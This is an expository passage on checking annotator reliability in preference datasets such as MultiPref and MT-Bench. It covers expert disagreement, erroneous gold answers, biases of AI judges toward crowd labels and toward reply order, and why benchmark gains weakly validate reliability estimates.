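When nobody can construct a correct answer, developers usually turn to experts, who also make errors. If an expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, an annotator with 80% accuracy will match the expert on 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The expert's errors lower every annotator's measured accuracy and shrink the differences between annotators, but they don't change the ranking. A majority vote of three such experts, with independent errors, is right 97% of the time.

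Checking against known answers is harder with preference data, because experts may disagree about what makes a reply good. The two experts on each MultiPref item gave different labels about half the time, so using their labels as the truth requires a rule for resolving disagreements. Jha tried several rules, and the share of items on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule. Keeping only items where the two experts agreed with each other, and the two crowdworkers did too, avoids the need for a rule. But it leaves only 27.6% of the data, and those items are probably easier than the rest.

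Two groups of experts can also differ from each other about as much as experts differ from the crowd. MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, has labels from its own authors and from experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of such items. A crowdworker who contradicts the experts on a tenth of clear items may therefore be no less reliable than another expert.

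When annotators disagree with a gold answer, the gold answer is sometimes wrong. In Snow and colleagues' word-meaning task, the majority disagreed with the gold answer on only one of 177 items. Nine of the ten workers had recognised "the Egyptian president" as the head of a country, but the gold answer was the head of a company. When several accurate annotators contradict a gold answer, someone should reread the item before marking them wrong.

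An AI judge is a cheaper source of reference answers, but it can favour one group of annotators. Jha tested three open-weight models on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Swapping the order of the two replies also reversed the models' preferences on 24% to 45% of items. A developer who uses an AI judge should at least run it on each pair in both orders and compare a sample of its answers with those of specialists.

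MultiPref would allow a better test of reliability estimates than random flips do. A developer could fit a model to the crowdworkers' labels alone, then check whether crowdworkers with high estimated reliability agree more often with the experts on comparisons where the experts are unanimous. Cao and colleagues estimated reliabilities for all 227 MultiPref annotators but report no such check. This test would still measure agreement with these particular experts, whose tastes could affect the result.

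### Why a better benchmark score is weak evidence

Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO improves language models' win rates, but this does not show that its reliability estimates are correct. The largest gain came from data without annotator identifiers, so it cannot have come from knowing which annotators were reliable.

Even when annotator identifiers are available, very different reliabilities can lead to the same training data. If three annotators label a pair and their estimated accuracies are 70%, 75% and 80%, any two together outweigh the third. The weighted vote always matches the majority vote, so a benchmark could not show whether the estimates were right. The simulation of retail product names had a similar problem because the simple weighting rule gave the typical expert and the typical mediocre annotator the same final weight of 2.0.

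Averages can also hide many wrong answers. When Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by the experts' labels and then by the crowd's, the two rankings were identical, even though the groups had picked opposite winners on individual items. The match was partly luck, since two of the chatbots had win rates only 0.8 percentage points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would have swapped places. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would change the ranking 28% of the time with six chatbots and 86% of the time with ten.

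A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. If all the annotators are about equally good, or each pair has many labels, correct reliabilities will barely change the inferred answers. A more specific test is to shuffle the estimated reliabilities among the annotators, hold them fixed, and train again. If the benchmark score doesn't fall, the improvement came from something other than knowing which annotators to trust.
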